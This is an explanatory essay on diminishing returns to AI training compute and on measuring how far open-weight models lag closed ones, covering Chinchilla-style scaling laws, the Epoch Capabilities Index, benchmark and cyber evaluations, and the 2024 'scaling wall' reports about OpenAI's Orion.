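# Diminishing returns to AI training compute, and how to judge whether inference-time compute will widen the leaders' lead

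## How AI models are trained, and what more compute should buy

A large language model is a program that predicts text. Developers build one by adjusting billions of numbers, called parameters, until its predictions fit a very large body of writing. They then train it further to follow instructions and solve problems. The total arithmetic used to train a model is its training compute, measured in FLOP (floating-point operations, meaning single additions or multiplications). The largest training run known to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in the field, is that of xAI's Grok 4, which used about 5×10^26 FLOP.

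More training compute has made better models for as long as researchers have measured the relationship, but each increase brings a smaller improvement than the last. A leading company therefore has to multiply its spending to gain a little, while a company some way behind can gain the same amount for much less money. Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025) conclude from this, in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, that even companies whose compute grows exponentially faster than everyone else's "will eventually have little advantage in capabilities". On that view, the lead of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google over the makers of freely downloadable models should gradually disappear.

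Leading developers may stay ahead even if each increase in training compute improves their models less than the last. Since late 2024, developers have sold reasoning models, which use extra compute while they work on a question, and the returns to this compute need not diminish in the same way as the returns to training compute. Some new methods and architectures may also save more compute the larger the training run, which would favour the developers who can afford the largest runs.

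### Three places to spend compute

Training begins with pretraining. The model takes in a passage and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). The training algorithm then adjusts the parameters to raise the probability of the token that actually came next, and repeats this over trillions of tokens. The total compute is C ≈ 6ND floating-point operations (FLOP), where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. For each token, making a prediction takes two operations per parameter, one multiplication and one addition, and calculating the adjustment takes about four more. Training a model with 70 billion parameters on 1.4 trillion tokens takes about 5.9×10^23 FLOP.

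Reinforcement learning (RL) follows pretraining. The model attempts tasks whose results a program or another model can check, such as solving a maths problem or fixing code that fails a test, and training makes the successful attempts more likely. Much of the compute at this stage goes into generating the attempts. Developers use RL to produce reasoning models, which write out lengthy intermediate work before they answer. OpenAI introduced the first, o1-preview and o1-mini, in September 2024.

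Developers use the rest of the compute, called inference-time compute, to run the trained model. Producing one token takes roughly two operations per parameter, so a model that writes ten times as much reasoning before answering uses about ten times as much compute. Developers can also have a model try a problem many times, or have several copies work on it together. A developer pays for training once but for inference on every question, so the two are hard to compare in a single budget.

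By December 2024, when the press was reporting that scaling was "hitting a wall", people were already arguing about what to count when judging progress. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, responded in a passage that Willison (2024) reposted. He agreed that larger models were gaining less on hard benchmarks than their predecessors had, but said that anyone judging progress now also had to count the compute used after training.

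Who can spend compute at each stage depends on who has access to the model's parameters. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google mostly sell closed models, which customers can use only through the developer's service. DeepSeek and Alibaba, among others, publish open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, run and train further. A follower that starts from published parameters avoids the cost of pretraining.

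Raw FLOP counts also omit gains in efficiency. Every year, better data, methods and architectures let developers reach the same performance with fewer operations, which researchers call algorithmic progress. Effective compute is training compute multiplied by this gain in efficiency. If this year's methods are three times as efficient as last year's, a run of 10^26 FLOP has an effective compute of 3×10^26 FLOP, because a developer using last year's methods would need that much to match it.

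### Loss, and the law that describes it

The standard way to measure the returns to pretraining compute is by how much it lowers the loss, the model's average error in predicting text it has not seen. The loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next, averaged over many tokens. A model that always gave the right token a probability of 1 would have a loss of 0. Always giving it a probability of 1/6 would produce a loss of 1.79, so a model with a loss near 1.8 is about as uncertain as someone guessing the roll of a die.

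The relationship between loss and compute usually takes this form:

L(C) = A·C^(−α) + L0

Here C is training compute and L is the resulting loss. L0 is a floor that no amount of compute can remove, because people can continue most sentences in several sensible ways and no model can predict with certainty which they will choose. The other term, A·C^(−α), is the reducible loss. A only sets its scale. The exponent α matters more, because it determines how fast the reducible loss shrinks as compute grows. Multiplying compute by k multiplies the reducible loss by k^(−α), wherever on the curve you start.

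Researchers got to this form in two steps. The first was *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), by Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues at OpenAI. They trained transformers, the type of neural network behind nearly all current language models, with between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters, on between 22 million and 23 billion tokens. Plotted on logarithmic axes, loss against compute made a straight line, which indicates a power law. The exponent was 0.050 and the fit had no floor. Ten times the compute multiplied the whole loss by 0.89, and halving the loss would have taken about a million times the compute. The paper already noted "diminishing returns with increasing scale".

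Kaplan and colleagues knew that the line had to flatten eventually, because natural language is never fully predictable. Past a certain point, their compute trend also predicted a lower loss than the amount of training data could support. They estimated that this point was around 10^24 FLOP, give or take a factor of ten. Grok 4's training run used several hundred times that much compute.

The floor came with Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*. The team, at DeepMind, asked how to divide a fixed compute budget between a bigger model and more training text. They trained over 400 models, with 70 million to 16 billion parameters, and estimated the best division in three ways. One was to train each model size over four different lengths and pick out, at 1,500 levels of compute, whichever run had the lowest loss. Another was to fix nine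 budgets, from 6×10^18 to 3×10^21 FLOP, and vary the model size within each. Loss then traced a valley, and a parabola fitted to it gave the best size. Last, they fitted one formula to all the final losses:

L(N, D) = L0 + P/N^p + Q/D^q

The middle term is the penalty for having too few parameters, and the last is the penalty for having too little training text. Under a fixed budget C = 6ND, a larger model leaves compute for fewer tokens, so reducing the first penalty increases the second. The best size is the one where a small change in N lowers one penalty exactly as much as it raises the other. At that size, both penalties shrink in proportion to C^(−α), where α = pq/(p+q). The fitted values were p = 0.339 and q = 0.285, which give α = 0.155.

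All three methods implied that model size and training data should grow in roughly equal proportion. With ten times the compute, each should be about 3.2 times as large, whereas Kaplan's results had implied 5.5 times the parameters and 1.8 times the data. To test this, Hoffmann and colleagues trained Chinchilla with the same compute as Gopher, an earlier DeepMind model with 280 billion parameters and 300 billion training tokens. Chinchilla had a quarter as many parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. It scored 67.5% on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, more than 7 points above Gopher, and beat it on most other tests.

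Practitioners still use these laws, mostly for planning. Weng, in *Understanding Scaling Laws in Deep Learning*, says they are essentially about "how to allocate precious compute optimally between N and D", where N is the number of parameters and D is the amount of training data. Chinchilla's ratio of about 20 tokens per parameter became a rule of thumb, but *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) stresses that it only minimises training loss for a given training budget. A company that expects to answer billions of questions has good reason to train a smaller model on far more text than the rule suggests, accepting a slightly worse return on training to save on every answer.

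### A worked example

Gundlach and colleagues use the Chinchilla fit with rounded constants:

L = 1070·C^(−0.155) + 1.7

At 10^26 FLOP, C^(−0.155) is 10^(−4.03), or about 0.0000933. Multiplied by 1070 that makes a reducible loss of 0.100, and a total loss of 1.800. The same sum for other sizes gives:

| Training compute (FLOP) | Reducible loss | Total loss | Bought by the last tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|
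| 10^24 | 0.204 | 1.904 | |
| 10^25 | 0.143 | 1.843 | 0.061 |
| 10^26 | 0.100 | 1.800 | 0.043 |
| 10^27 | 0.070 | 1.770 | 0.030 |
| 10^28 | 0.049 | 1.749 | 0.021 |

Each tenfold increase in compute removes 30% of the remaining reducible loss, because 10^(−0.155) is 0.70. Since the percentage stays the same while the remaining loss shrinks, each step takes ten times as much compute as the one before and produces a 30% smaller reduction. Halving the reducible loss takes 2^(1/0.155), or roughly 90, times the compute.

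If one company has ten times the compute of another, its loss on the curve is 0.043 lower when the follower is at 10^25 FLOP, and 0.021 lower once both have increased their compute a hundredfold. This is a simple case of the convergence argument. Gundlach and colleagues show that even when the leader's budget keeps growing relative to the follower's, the gap in loss widens to a peak and then closes.

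Diminishing returns shrink the gap in loss between the leader and the follower, so the leader's advantage matters less if loss is what matters. But they don't shorten the leader's lead in time. Suppose the leader has ten times the follower's compute and both companies multiply their compute by five every year. The follower then needs about 17 months to reach the leader's current compute, whether the two stand at 10^25 and 10^26 or at 10^27 and 10^28.

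Loss may not be what matters. It is averaged over every token, including the easy ones, so a drop of 0.03 can reflect large gains on a few tokens. Suppose one token in a thousand depends on correct arithmetic, and a model raises the probability it gives the right digit from 5% to 90%. The model has learned to calculate, but its average loss has fallen by only 0.003. The 0.03 drop from 10^26 to 10^27 FLOP could come from learning ten such skills. Gundlach and colleagues concede the point, using arithmetic as their own example. They also consider tasks with many steps, where small differences compound. A model that gets each step right 95% of the time finishes a 20-step task 36% of the time, while one at 90% finishes it 12% of the time.

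Loss only loosely predicts any particular ability. Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* that average loss falls along a smooth curve, but some individual tasks improve steadily with scale, others plateau, and a few get worse. Estimates of diminishing returns in practical terms can also be far off. In 2023 CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, reported that raising a training budget from $10 million to $100 million lifted the share of AI-written programs that passed their tests from about 65% to 75%. It projected that a billion dollars would reach only about 80% and a trillion 90%. Record pass rates were already above those figures when the report came out, because users had found better ways to use existing models.

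### How far to trust the fit

The numbers in the table carry more digits than they deserve. The largest of Hoffmann's nine fixed budgets was 3×10^21 FLOP, so a reading at 10^26 extrapolates about 30,000 times beyond it. (Chinchilla itself, at nearly 6×10^23, is a check part of the way along.)

The constants are also unreliable. *Chinchilla Scaling*, a replication by Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) using data reconstructed from the original paper, found that the published formula fitted those data poorly. The optimiser that chose the constants had stopped too early, and the stated error margins were implausibly narrow. For Gopher's compute budget, the original formula gives a best model size of 40 billion parameters. The corrected constants give about 72 billion, almost exactly the size of the Chinchilla model, which performed very well.

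The correction changes the numbers in the worked example but not its shape. *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (Pearce and Song, 2024) gives an exponent of 0.178 with the corrected constants, instead of 0.155, and a floor of 1.82. Each tenfold increase in compute then removes 34% of the reducible loss, and halving that loss takes about 50 times the compute instead of 90. At 10^26 FLOP, the remaining reducible loss is 0.063 instead of 0.100. Any estimate of the gain from the next tenfold increase should give at least this range.

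The error in Kaplan's fit was more expensive, because developers followed it for two years and built models that were too large for the amount of text they trained on. Pearce and Song attribute most of the error to how Kaplan's team counted parameters. The team left out those that turn tokens into numbers and back, which make up a large share of a small model and almost none of a big one, and most of the team's models were small. Leaving the same parameters out of Chinchilla's formula, over the same range of sizes, gives a result close to Kaplan's. Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024), in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, re-ran the experiments and attributed the error to the uncounted compute of the last layer and two faults in how the small models were trained. After correcting all three, they got Chinchilla's result.

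The other important difference is that Kaplan's curve leaves out the floor, the level below which loss cannot fall. *A quick note on AI scaling asymptotes* observed in 2022 that the two curves stay close over a certain range and then diverge. On Kaplan's curve, every tenfold increase in compute cuts the entire loss by 11% indefinitely, whereas on Hoffmann's the loss soon nears the floor and more compute barely reduces it. The curves are hard to tell apart using a set of small training runs, but they lead to very different forecasts for a leader with a hundred times more compute.

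Newer work has identified more ways that scaling laws can mislead. Many teams save money by running their experiments at a single ratio of tokens to parameters, usually 20. *Tokens-per-Parameter Coverage Is Critical for Robust LLM Scaling Law Extrapolation* (2026) reports that when such fits were tested on models trained at other ratios, Chinchilla's formula explained 78% of the variation in loss on average, and Kaplan's 50%. This matters because developers now deliberately train at ratios far from 20. *(Mis)Fitting* (2025), a survey of more than 50 scaling-law papers, found that choices in the set-up can change the conclusions and that papers often leave out the details needed to check them. Scaling curves also describe only the runs that go well. *Scaling is Subtler than it Seems* (2026), a practitioner's essay, argues that bigger models don't produce better results automatically, and that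 getting those results takes careful engineering.

One line of theory suggests that at least the scaling exponent does not depend on how much a company spends. *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language* (Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues, 2026) predicts exponents from two properties of text alone: how quickly the correlation between two tokens fades with the distance between them, and how much each extra word of context narrows down the next one. The predictions matched experiments with two kinds of model. If that holds generally, leaders and followers that train on the same sort of text will follow the same curve. However, the experiments used small datasets, and the theory covers only the case where the amount of data limits performance.

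### How fast training compute is growing

The improvement the curve allows each year depends on how fast developers increase training compute. In the November 2026 update of *Trends in AI*, Epoch AI estimates that training compute for frontier language models has grown 5 times a year since 2020 (90% interval 4 to 6 times), doubling every 5.2 months. In 2023, CSET thought it saw the first signs of a slowdown, but none followed, according to Epoch's figures. These figures are estimates, however, since the makers of closed models rarely publish their compute, and the largest known training run, Grok 4, dates from July 2025.

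Under the worked example's fit, a fivefold increase in training compute each year removes 22% of the remaining reducible loss (19% at the low end of Epoch's interval, 24% at the high end). A developer starting from Grok 4's 5×10^26 FLOP would cut its reducible loss from 0.078 to 0.061 in the first year and to 0.047 in the second. Total loss would fall by about 1% in the first year and by less in each year after that. Halving the reducible loss would take about two years and nine months, during which the cost of a frontier training run would grow 3.5-fold a year, based on Epoch AI's figures. Better methods speed this up for all developers. If they tripled effective compute each year on top of the growth in FLOP, reducible loss would fall by 34% a year.

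Training compute has grown because developers have used more chips at once, better chips, and longer training runs, but run length is close to a limit. Epoch AI estimates that the length of frontier training runs has grown 1.4 times a year since 2020. Chips and methods keep improving, so a rival who starts later with better ones can finish ahead of a very long run. Epoch AI puts the longest sensible run at about nine months and expects developers to reach it around May 2027, with a 90% interval from August 2025 to September 2029. If runs stopped getting longer, compute growth would fall from 5 times to about 3.6 times a year, which under the fit means a yearly reduction of 18% instead of 22%. Developers could make up the difference with still more chips.

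The supply of chips also limits the growth of training compute. Epoch AI estimates that the combined computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter is growing by a factor of 2.5 a year, half the rate of frontier training compute. The leaders have outgrown the supply by taking a larger share of it. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* estimates that spending on compute is growing by a factor of 4 a year at Anthropic and 3 at OpenAI, with Anthropic's at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026. That figure covers everything Anthropic runs, including answering customers' questions, so it is a poor guide to the size of any single training run. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* argues that the top companies may hold a much larger share of the world's chips within a few years, after which their growth would depend more directly on chip production. If training compute grew by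 a factor of 2.5 a year, reducible loss would fall 13% a year.

Measured capability at the frontier has sped up, even though the trend in pretraining loss implies that progress should be slowing. On the Epoch Capabilities Index, which Epoch AI builds by combining many benchmarks into a single scale, the best models have gained 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared, compared with 6 points a year for models that do not reason. Loss and index points are different units, so the two trends cannot be compared directly, but the loss curve above gave no reason to expect an acceleration.

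Gundlach and colleagues allow for this, arguing that if inference-time compute only substitutes for training compute at some exchange rate, spending on it runs into the same diminishing returns and followers still catch up. But their curve describes a model approaching a fixed target, human-written text. RL and machine-generated training data change that target, and Gundlach and colleagues say they are unsure whether their mathematical model applies there. A model that learns from its own successful attempts can pick up skills that the text never contained, and L0 does not limit how good it can get at them.

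## Measuring how far ahead the leading models are

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google don't publish the pretraining loss of their models, so outsiders have to judge the lead from what the models can do. They can compare scores on a single benchmark or on an index that combines many benchmarks, or they can count the months a follower takes to reach a level the leader has already reached. In 2026, careful estimates of how far open-weight models trail closed ones ranged from three to ten months, and much of that spread comes from the choice of method.

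A single benchmark is the easiest measure to check, and it shows what kind of work the follower can't yet do. But it covers only one skill, and Epoch AI finds that benchmarks tend to saturate within one to three years, meaning that the best models all score near the maximum. An index lasts longer because its makers can keep adding harder tests, but a point on it means little to anyone who doesn't know the scale. A lead in months is easier to interpret, and it also has a practical use. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), explains that this lead is roughly the time defenders have to prepare before anyone can download a model with the hacking abilities of today's best closed ones.

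A lead can grow in points on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) while shrinking in months, because the conversion depends on how fast the frontier is moving. At the 6 points a year that non-reasoning models gained, a follower 8 points behind would need 16 months to reach the leader's current level. At the 14 points a year seen since the first reasoning models, it would need about 7 months.

### How the Epoch Capabilities Index works

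The index uses item response theory, a method from educational testing for comparing students who sat different exams. Epoch AI's *Methodology* assigns each model a capability C, and each benchmark a difficulty D and a slope α. The model's expected score on the benchmark is then:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. The slope determines how quickly scores rise around that point. WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks, and ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles, both have a difficulty of 145.4, but their slopes are 0.08 and 0.21 respectively. By the formula, two models with capabilities of 141.4 and 149.4 should score 42% and 58% on WeirdML, and 30% and 70% on ARC-AGI. On a benchmark with ARC-AGI's slope but a difficulty of only 120, they should score 98.9% and 99.8%, so the 8-point gap in capability would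 barely show in their scores.

Epoch AI estimates all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together, using only scores from 41 benchmarks (the number given in its *Overview*). Two models can be compared even if they took few of the same tests, because other models link the tests together. A model needs at least four scores between 10% and 90% to be included. The formula determines only relative positions, so Epoch AI sets the scale by placing Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. The method comes from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), a paper that Google DeepMind funded and helped to write. DeepMind's models are among those ranked, though Epoch AI has full control of the index.

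A single overall score doesn't show what each company's models are good at. *The Growing Pains of Frontier Models* (Amin, 2026) compared coding and science scores for 34 models from 10 companies. Anthropic's models scored on average 6.9 percentage points lower in science than their coding results would predict, while Google's scored 5.5 points higher. The more coding tests an index has relative to science tests, the more it would therefore tend to favour Anthropic over Google.

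### Four months, or seven?

Epoch AI used the index to estimate the gap between open and closed models from 1 January to 28 May 2026. The calculation runs as follows:

1. For each day, find the open-weight model with the highest score among those already released.
2. Create many bootstrap samples. Each one draws benchmark scores at random from the full set, so that some appear twice and others not at all, and refits the index to them. Every model's score shifts a little from sample to sample.
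3. Compare the open model, sample by sample, with each model that once held the record. If the open model scores higher in at least 5% of the samples, count it as having caught up.
4. Find the most recent date on which the record-holder was a model that the open one has caught up with. The time since then is the gap for that day.
5. Average the gap over all the days in the period.

The measured lead was four months. The average gap was 8 points, with a 90% confidence interval of 7 to 11, and calculating it doesn't require a rule for deciding when a model has caught up. Epoch AI had found an average lead of three months and about 7 points for January 2023 to October 2025.

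The 2026 result's two estimates of the gap, 8 points and four months, are inconsistent. At 14 points a year, 8 points corresponds to 6.9 months, and the confidence interval runs from 6.0 to 9.4 months, so four months is well outside it. Epoch AI compares the 8 points to the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released eight and a half months apart.

The rule for deciding when an open model has "caught up" accounts for most of the difference. An open model can pass the 5% test against a closed model that beats it in 95% of the samples, so four months is close to the shortest gap the data allow. When Epoch AI instead required the open model's central score to be higher than the closed model's, the gap grew to six months, which is within the range the points imply. The stricter rule is better for estimating the most likely gap.

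Under the 5% rule, a small change in an estimated probability can change the measured gap by almost two months, as GLM-5.2 shows. Z.ai, a company in Beijing, released the model's weights on 16 June 2026, and it scores 152.0 in the data that Epoch AI used in September. The first model to score higher was Gemini 3 Pro, with 153.1, on 18 November 2025, so GLM-5.2 was 6.9 months behind on its release under the stricter rule. A rough calculation that treats the published error margins as independent gives GLM-5.2 about a 26% chance of beating Gemini 3 Pro, which counts as catching up under the 5% rule, and about a 4% chance of beating the next record-holder, GPT-5.2 Pro, which doesn't. The gap is therefore measured from GPT-5.2 Pro's release on 11 December and is 6.1 months. If the 4% had been 5%, the gap would have been measured from the next record, on 5 February, and would have been 4.3 months.

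The 5% rule also shortens the measured gap when scores are uncertain. A model that has taken few tests has a less certain score, so it beats stronger rivals in more of the samples, even though neither model has changed. Epoch AI has since replaced the bootstrap in its main index with a Bayesian fit, and its published error margins are now much narrower. The 90% interval for Moonshot's open model Kimi K2.6 ran from 148 to 159 in the May data and from 149 to 153 in the September data. Some of the earlier width was probably error shared by all models, which cancels out when they are compared within the same sample. Even so, the narrower margins alone could make a new estimate of the gap under the 5% rule longer.

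### Why private tests show a longer lead

The lead in months can also be measured on individual benchmarks, without combining them into an index. At every 5% mark on a benchmark, the gap is the time between the first closed model passing that mark and the first open model passing it. This gives about 110 usable gaps across 17 benchmarks. In the first half of 2026, open models were 8 to 10 months behind on private benchmarks, whose questions are not public, and 4 to 6 months behind on public ones. Both gaps were smallest around January 2025, when DeepSeek released R1 four months after OpenAI's o1-preview, and both have grown since.

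These figures count a gap only once an open model has closed it, and date it to that model's release, so they measure how long recently closed gaps had lasted. A new model can close an old gap, as Kimi K2.5 did when it closed one of about ten months on the puzzle benchmark ARC-AGI-2, although overall it was less than ten months behind. Including such gaps makes this method's estimates longer than Epoch AI's on both public and private tests, so the method can't explain the difference between the two kinds of test.

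The most likely explanation for that difference is tuning to public tests. Public questions get into training data, and developers who check their progress against a public test end up making choices that raise their score on it. Epoch AI suspects that makers of open models tune more aggressively, and gives this as one reason its four-month figure may be too low.

The measured gap between two models can depend heavily on the test. *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), includes two software tests. On SWE-Bench Verified, a public set of real programming problems, GLM-5.2 scored 75% and GPT-5.5 scored 81%, a gap of 6 percentage points. On PortBench, a private test in which models rewrite command-line tools in another programming language, GLM-5.2 scored 42% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%, a gap of 36 points. GLM-5.2 trailed Anthropic's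 Claude Opus 4.8 by 12 points on SWE-Bench Verified and 19 on PortBench. Z.ai had placed GLM-5.2's coding ability between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, but on PortBench CAISI found it significantly weaker than the older Opus 4.6.

Private tests have their own biases, several of which exaggerate the lead. To keep their questions secret, evaluators often run Chinese open models through outside hosting companies, whose set-ups can make a model perform worse without the evaluators noticing. CAISI ruled this out for GLM-5.2 by running the weights on its own servers and first reproducing two of Z.ai's published results. Some private tests have also been exposed to developers of closed models. OpenAI had access to FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, and companies that sell models as a service may have seen ARC-AGI questions when evaluators submitted them. Either kind of exposure would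 make closed models reach a given score sooner. Benchmarks also tend to test more closed models than open ones, which gives closed models more chances of a lucky high score.

For work that doesn't resemble a published test, then, the private figure is probably the better guide, though ten months may be too high.

### The lead varies by skill

AISI tested GLM-5.2 on two kinds of hacking task in mid-2026. On 70 narrow tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program, it matched the best closed models from four months earlier. On a simulated attack on a company network, which AISI thinks would take a human expert about 20 hours, it got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. GLM-5.2 kept pace with the newer Opus 4.6 up to step 11 of 32 and then stalled. AISI can't tell whether it lacked hacking skill or the ability to keep a long plan going, and treats the network result as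 weaker evidence because it comes from fewer tests.

CAISI has an index of its own, built from 15 benchmarks and 35 models. It also uses item response theory, but estimates a difficulty for every question and gives all questions the same slope. With these results, GLM-5.2 can be placed in several ways:

| Measure | Closed model or level compared | GLM-5.2's lag at release |
|---|---|---|
| CAISI, cyber | Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | 4 months |
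| AISI, narrow cyber tasks | Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, February 2026 | 4 months |
| CAISI, overall | GPT-5.2, December 2025 | 6 months |
| AISI, simulated network attack | Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | just under 7 months |
| ECI, stricter rule | first model to score higher, November 2025 | 7 months |
| ECI, points divided by 14 a year | 10.5 points below Claude Fable 5 | 9 months |

The last figure is the longest because the frontier had been moving faster than its long-run trend. It gained 9.4 points in under seven months from Gemini 3 Pro to Claude Fable 5, or about 17 points a year. Dividing by 14 assumes that GLM-5.2's successors will cover the same distance at the slower long-run pace.

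In October 2026, Epoch AI published a separate estimate for cyber capabilities. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* puts Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3, level with the closed frontier of six to seven months earlier. That lag is longer than Epoch AI's four months for general capability, but the two estimates cover different periods, and the stricter rule also gave six months for general capability in the spring. The difference therefore doesn't show that open models are weaker at hacking than at other things. Open models were also about seven months behind in September on Epoch AI's test of reasoning about photographs of half-assembled IKEA furniture.

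### Estimates since May

Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, which collects its work on the subject, lists no general estimate newer than May, but the September data are enough to calculate one. Moonshot's Kimi K3 came out on 16 July and scored 157.3, which is 5.2 points below the 162.5 of Claude Fable 5, still the record holder in mid-August. At 14 points a year, that gap equals 4.4 months. Under the stricter rule, Kimi K3 was 5.3 months behind on 13 August, because GPT-5.4 Pro had passed its score on 5 March. The gap in points was half what it had been when GLM-5.2 came out, a month before Kimi K3. The best open-model score rises in jumps, so the lead on any one day depends heavily on who released a model most recently, and an average over several months is more reliable.

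The newest figures are about the same. Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) measures how long open models took to reach earlier frontier scores. On 3 December, it put Kimi K3.1 Pro 93 days behind the frontier and Amazon's Ergo 177 days behind. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that Moonshot's model matched Mythos 5, a June model from Anthropic, on three new simulated networks. Moonshot launched Kimi K3.1 Pro in October but published the weights in November, so the lag is four months counting to the launch or five counting to the weights. A comparison of open and closed models should use the date of the weights.

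The evidence doesn't establish that the lead is steadily growing or shrinking. A lead of three to five months is shorter than the six months that the stricter rule gave for the spring, but AISI concludes that the gap in cyber has "broadly held" since July, when it estimated four to seven months. The July estimate was down from six to ten months for most of 2025. The general gap on private benchmarks, however, grew over part of the same period.

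All these estimates also leave out models that the leading companies have trained but not released, so they measure the lead in products.

### Mistakes that distort the comparison

Tests can hide the leaders' advantage when several models score near the maximum. On three mathematics tests that CAISI ran, GLM-5.2 scored between 95% and 99%, and on one of them it outscored Claude Mythos Preview, a far stronger model. Such tests can also hide a gap between two leading models. Epoch AI found that early comparisons of Mythos Preview with GPT-5.5 relied on cyber tests that both had nearly maxed out, which obscured how much better Mythos Preview was at turning a software flaw into a working attack. On ExploitBench, a newer test of this skill, CAISI measured 57% for Mythos Preview, 41% for GPT-5.5 and 21% for GLM-5.2. Amin offers a quick check for this problem, which is to compare how far apart the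 top models score on different tests. The top five coding models were within 1.3 percentage points of one another on SWE-Bench Verified but 9.1 points apart on a science test, so the coding test could no longer rank them.

Using the same tests for every year causes a related error. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) argue in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that each benchmark is suited to models from a particular era. An old test makes the followers appear to have caught up because the leaders have no room left to improve on it, and a new test can't separate the older models because they all score near zero.

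Scores also depend on how much inference-time compute a model may use. When GPT-5.4 ran at a higher reasoning setting, its science score rose by 7.8 percentage points relative to what its coding score predicted. Comparing one model at its highest setting with another at its default therefore mixes differences in model quality with differences in compute. CAISI and AISI avoid this by giving every model the same token limit, but token prices differ between models. At list prices, 100 million tokens on AISI's simulated network cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. For the same amount of money, the open models may be closer to the leaders than the equal-token results suggest.

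The last mistake is to treat the gap between open and closed models as the gap between China and the United States. On the 17 benchmarks, counting only Chinese open models gives nearly the same gap as counting all open models from mid-2024 on, but a notably larger one before then. The two comparisons still differ. Ergo is an American open-weight model, and Alibaba's Qwen 3.6 Plus is a Chinese closed model that scored about a point higher on the ECI than the best open-weight model when it was released in March 2026. CAISI compares countries and Epoch AI compares types of access, so their results can differ without contradicting each other.

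The gap between the best open and closed models also does not apply to every company that sells closed models. In July 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI were within about 1.5 points of each other at the top of the ECI. Google's best model at the time, Gemini 3.1 Pro, was almost 8 points below the record and nearly 3 points below Kimi K3.

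## Checking whether bigger training runs still pay off

Companies that can afford the largest training runs benefit from them only if those runs still produce better models. In late 2024, several news organisations reported that the runs no longer did. In November and December 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic published the pretraining loss of their own models, and both were still falling. OpenAI's had barely changed for almost three years and then dropped steeply. That is hard to reconcile with a general slowdown, but OpenAI didn't publish how much compute each model used, so outsiders can't work out how much compute the improvement took.

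### How to read a scaling chart

Charts of AI progress usually put compute on a logarithmic axis, where each equal step to the right multiplies it by ten. Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, argued in *The Scaling Paradox* (2025) and in *Inference Scaling and the Log-x Chart* that such charts make poor returns look healthy. A straight line on one of them means:

score = a + b·log10(C)

Here C is compute and b is the score gain from each tenfold increase in compute. Going from 10^25 to 10^26 FLOP adds b to the score and takes an extra 9×10^25 FLOP. Adding b again takes an extra 9×10^26 FLOP. The gain per extra FLOP is b/(2.3·C), which is inversely proportional to the compute already in use, so a developer must raise its spending exponentially to keep its scores rising steadily.

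Ord also applies the argument to Kaplan's 2020 power law. If loss falls with the 0.05 power of compute, the compute needed rises with the twentieth power of the improvement. Under the Chinchilla fit, the compute needed also rises faster than the improvement, but less steeply. In the worked example, each extra FLOP between 10^26 and 10^27 reduced loss, on average, by about a fourteenth as much as one between 10^25 and 10^26.

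Ord's arithmetic is right. The usual reply is that loss is a misleading unit because it is logarithmic, so small changes in it compound over many tokens. A fall from 0.91 to 0.76, roughly what OpenAI achieved between GPT-4 and the autumn of 2026, raises the typical probability of the right answer for a single token from 40% to 47%. Over a passage of 100 tokens, the newer model gives the true text about three million times the probability that the older one did. A long program or proof also depends on many good choices in a row, even though it doesn't have to match a particular text word for word.

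A straight line on a logarithmic axis shows that each step takes far more compute than the last, but only tests of ability can measure how much a step is worth.

The horizontal axis also matters, because many charts plot models by release date instead of compute. A flat stretch on one of these charts can mean that extra compute didn't improve the models or that the developer didn't use any extra compute, and the chart doesn't show which. Much of the argument about a slowdown has confused these two explanations.

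### Orion, the model that was supposed to show a wall

OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023 and called a planned successor Orion internally. On 9 November 2024, The Information reported that employees who had tested Orion found it better than GPT-4, but that the improvement was much smaller than the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4. On some tasks, including coding, it wasn't reliably better. Two days later Reuters quoted Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who had left that year, as saying that results from scaling up pretraining had plateaued. Bloomberg then reported that new models at Google and Anthropic were disappointing too. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, responded on social media that "there is no wall". In December The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had done at least two large training runs for its next model and had run into problems each time. It put the computing cost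 of a six-month run at around half a billion dollars.

The most popular explanation was a shortage of good human-written text. The Information described a new team at OpenAI working on that problem, partly by using machine-generated data. Engineering problems were another possible explanation, since a fault anywhere in a very large run can waste weeks.

Orion could also have fallen short of expectations without anything having gone wrong. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4's training compute was about 2.1×10^25 FLOP, some 67 times GPT-3's. Andrej Karpathy, a former OpenAI researcher, put Orion's at roughly ten times GPT-4's. On a logarithmic scale, that increase is only a little over half the size of the previous one, so anyone who expected an equal leap was likely to be disappointed.

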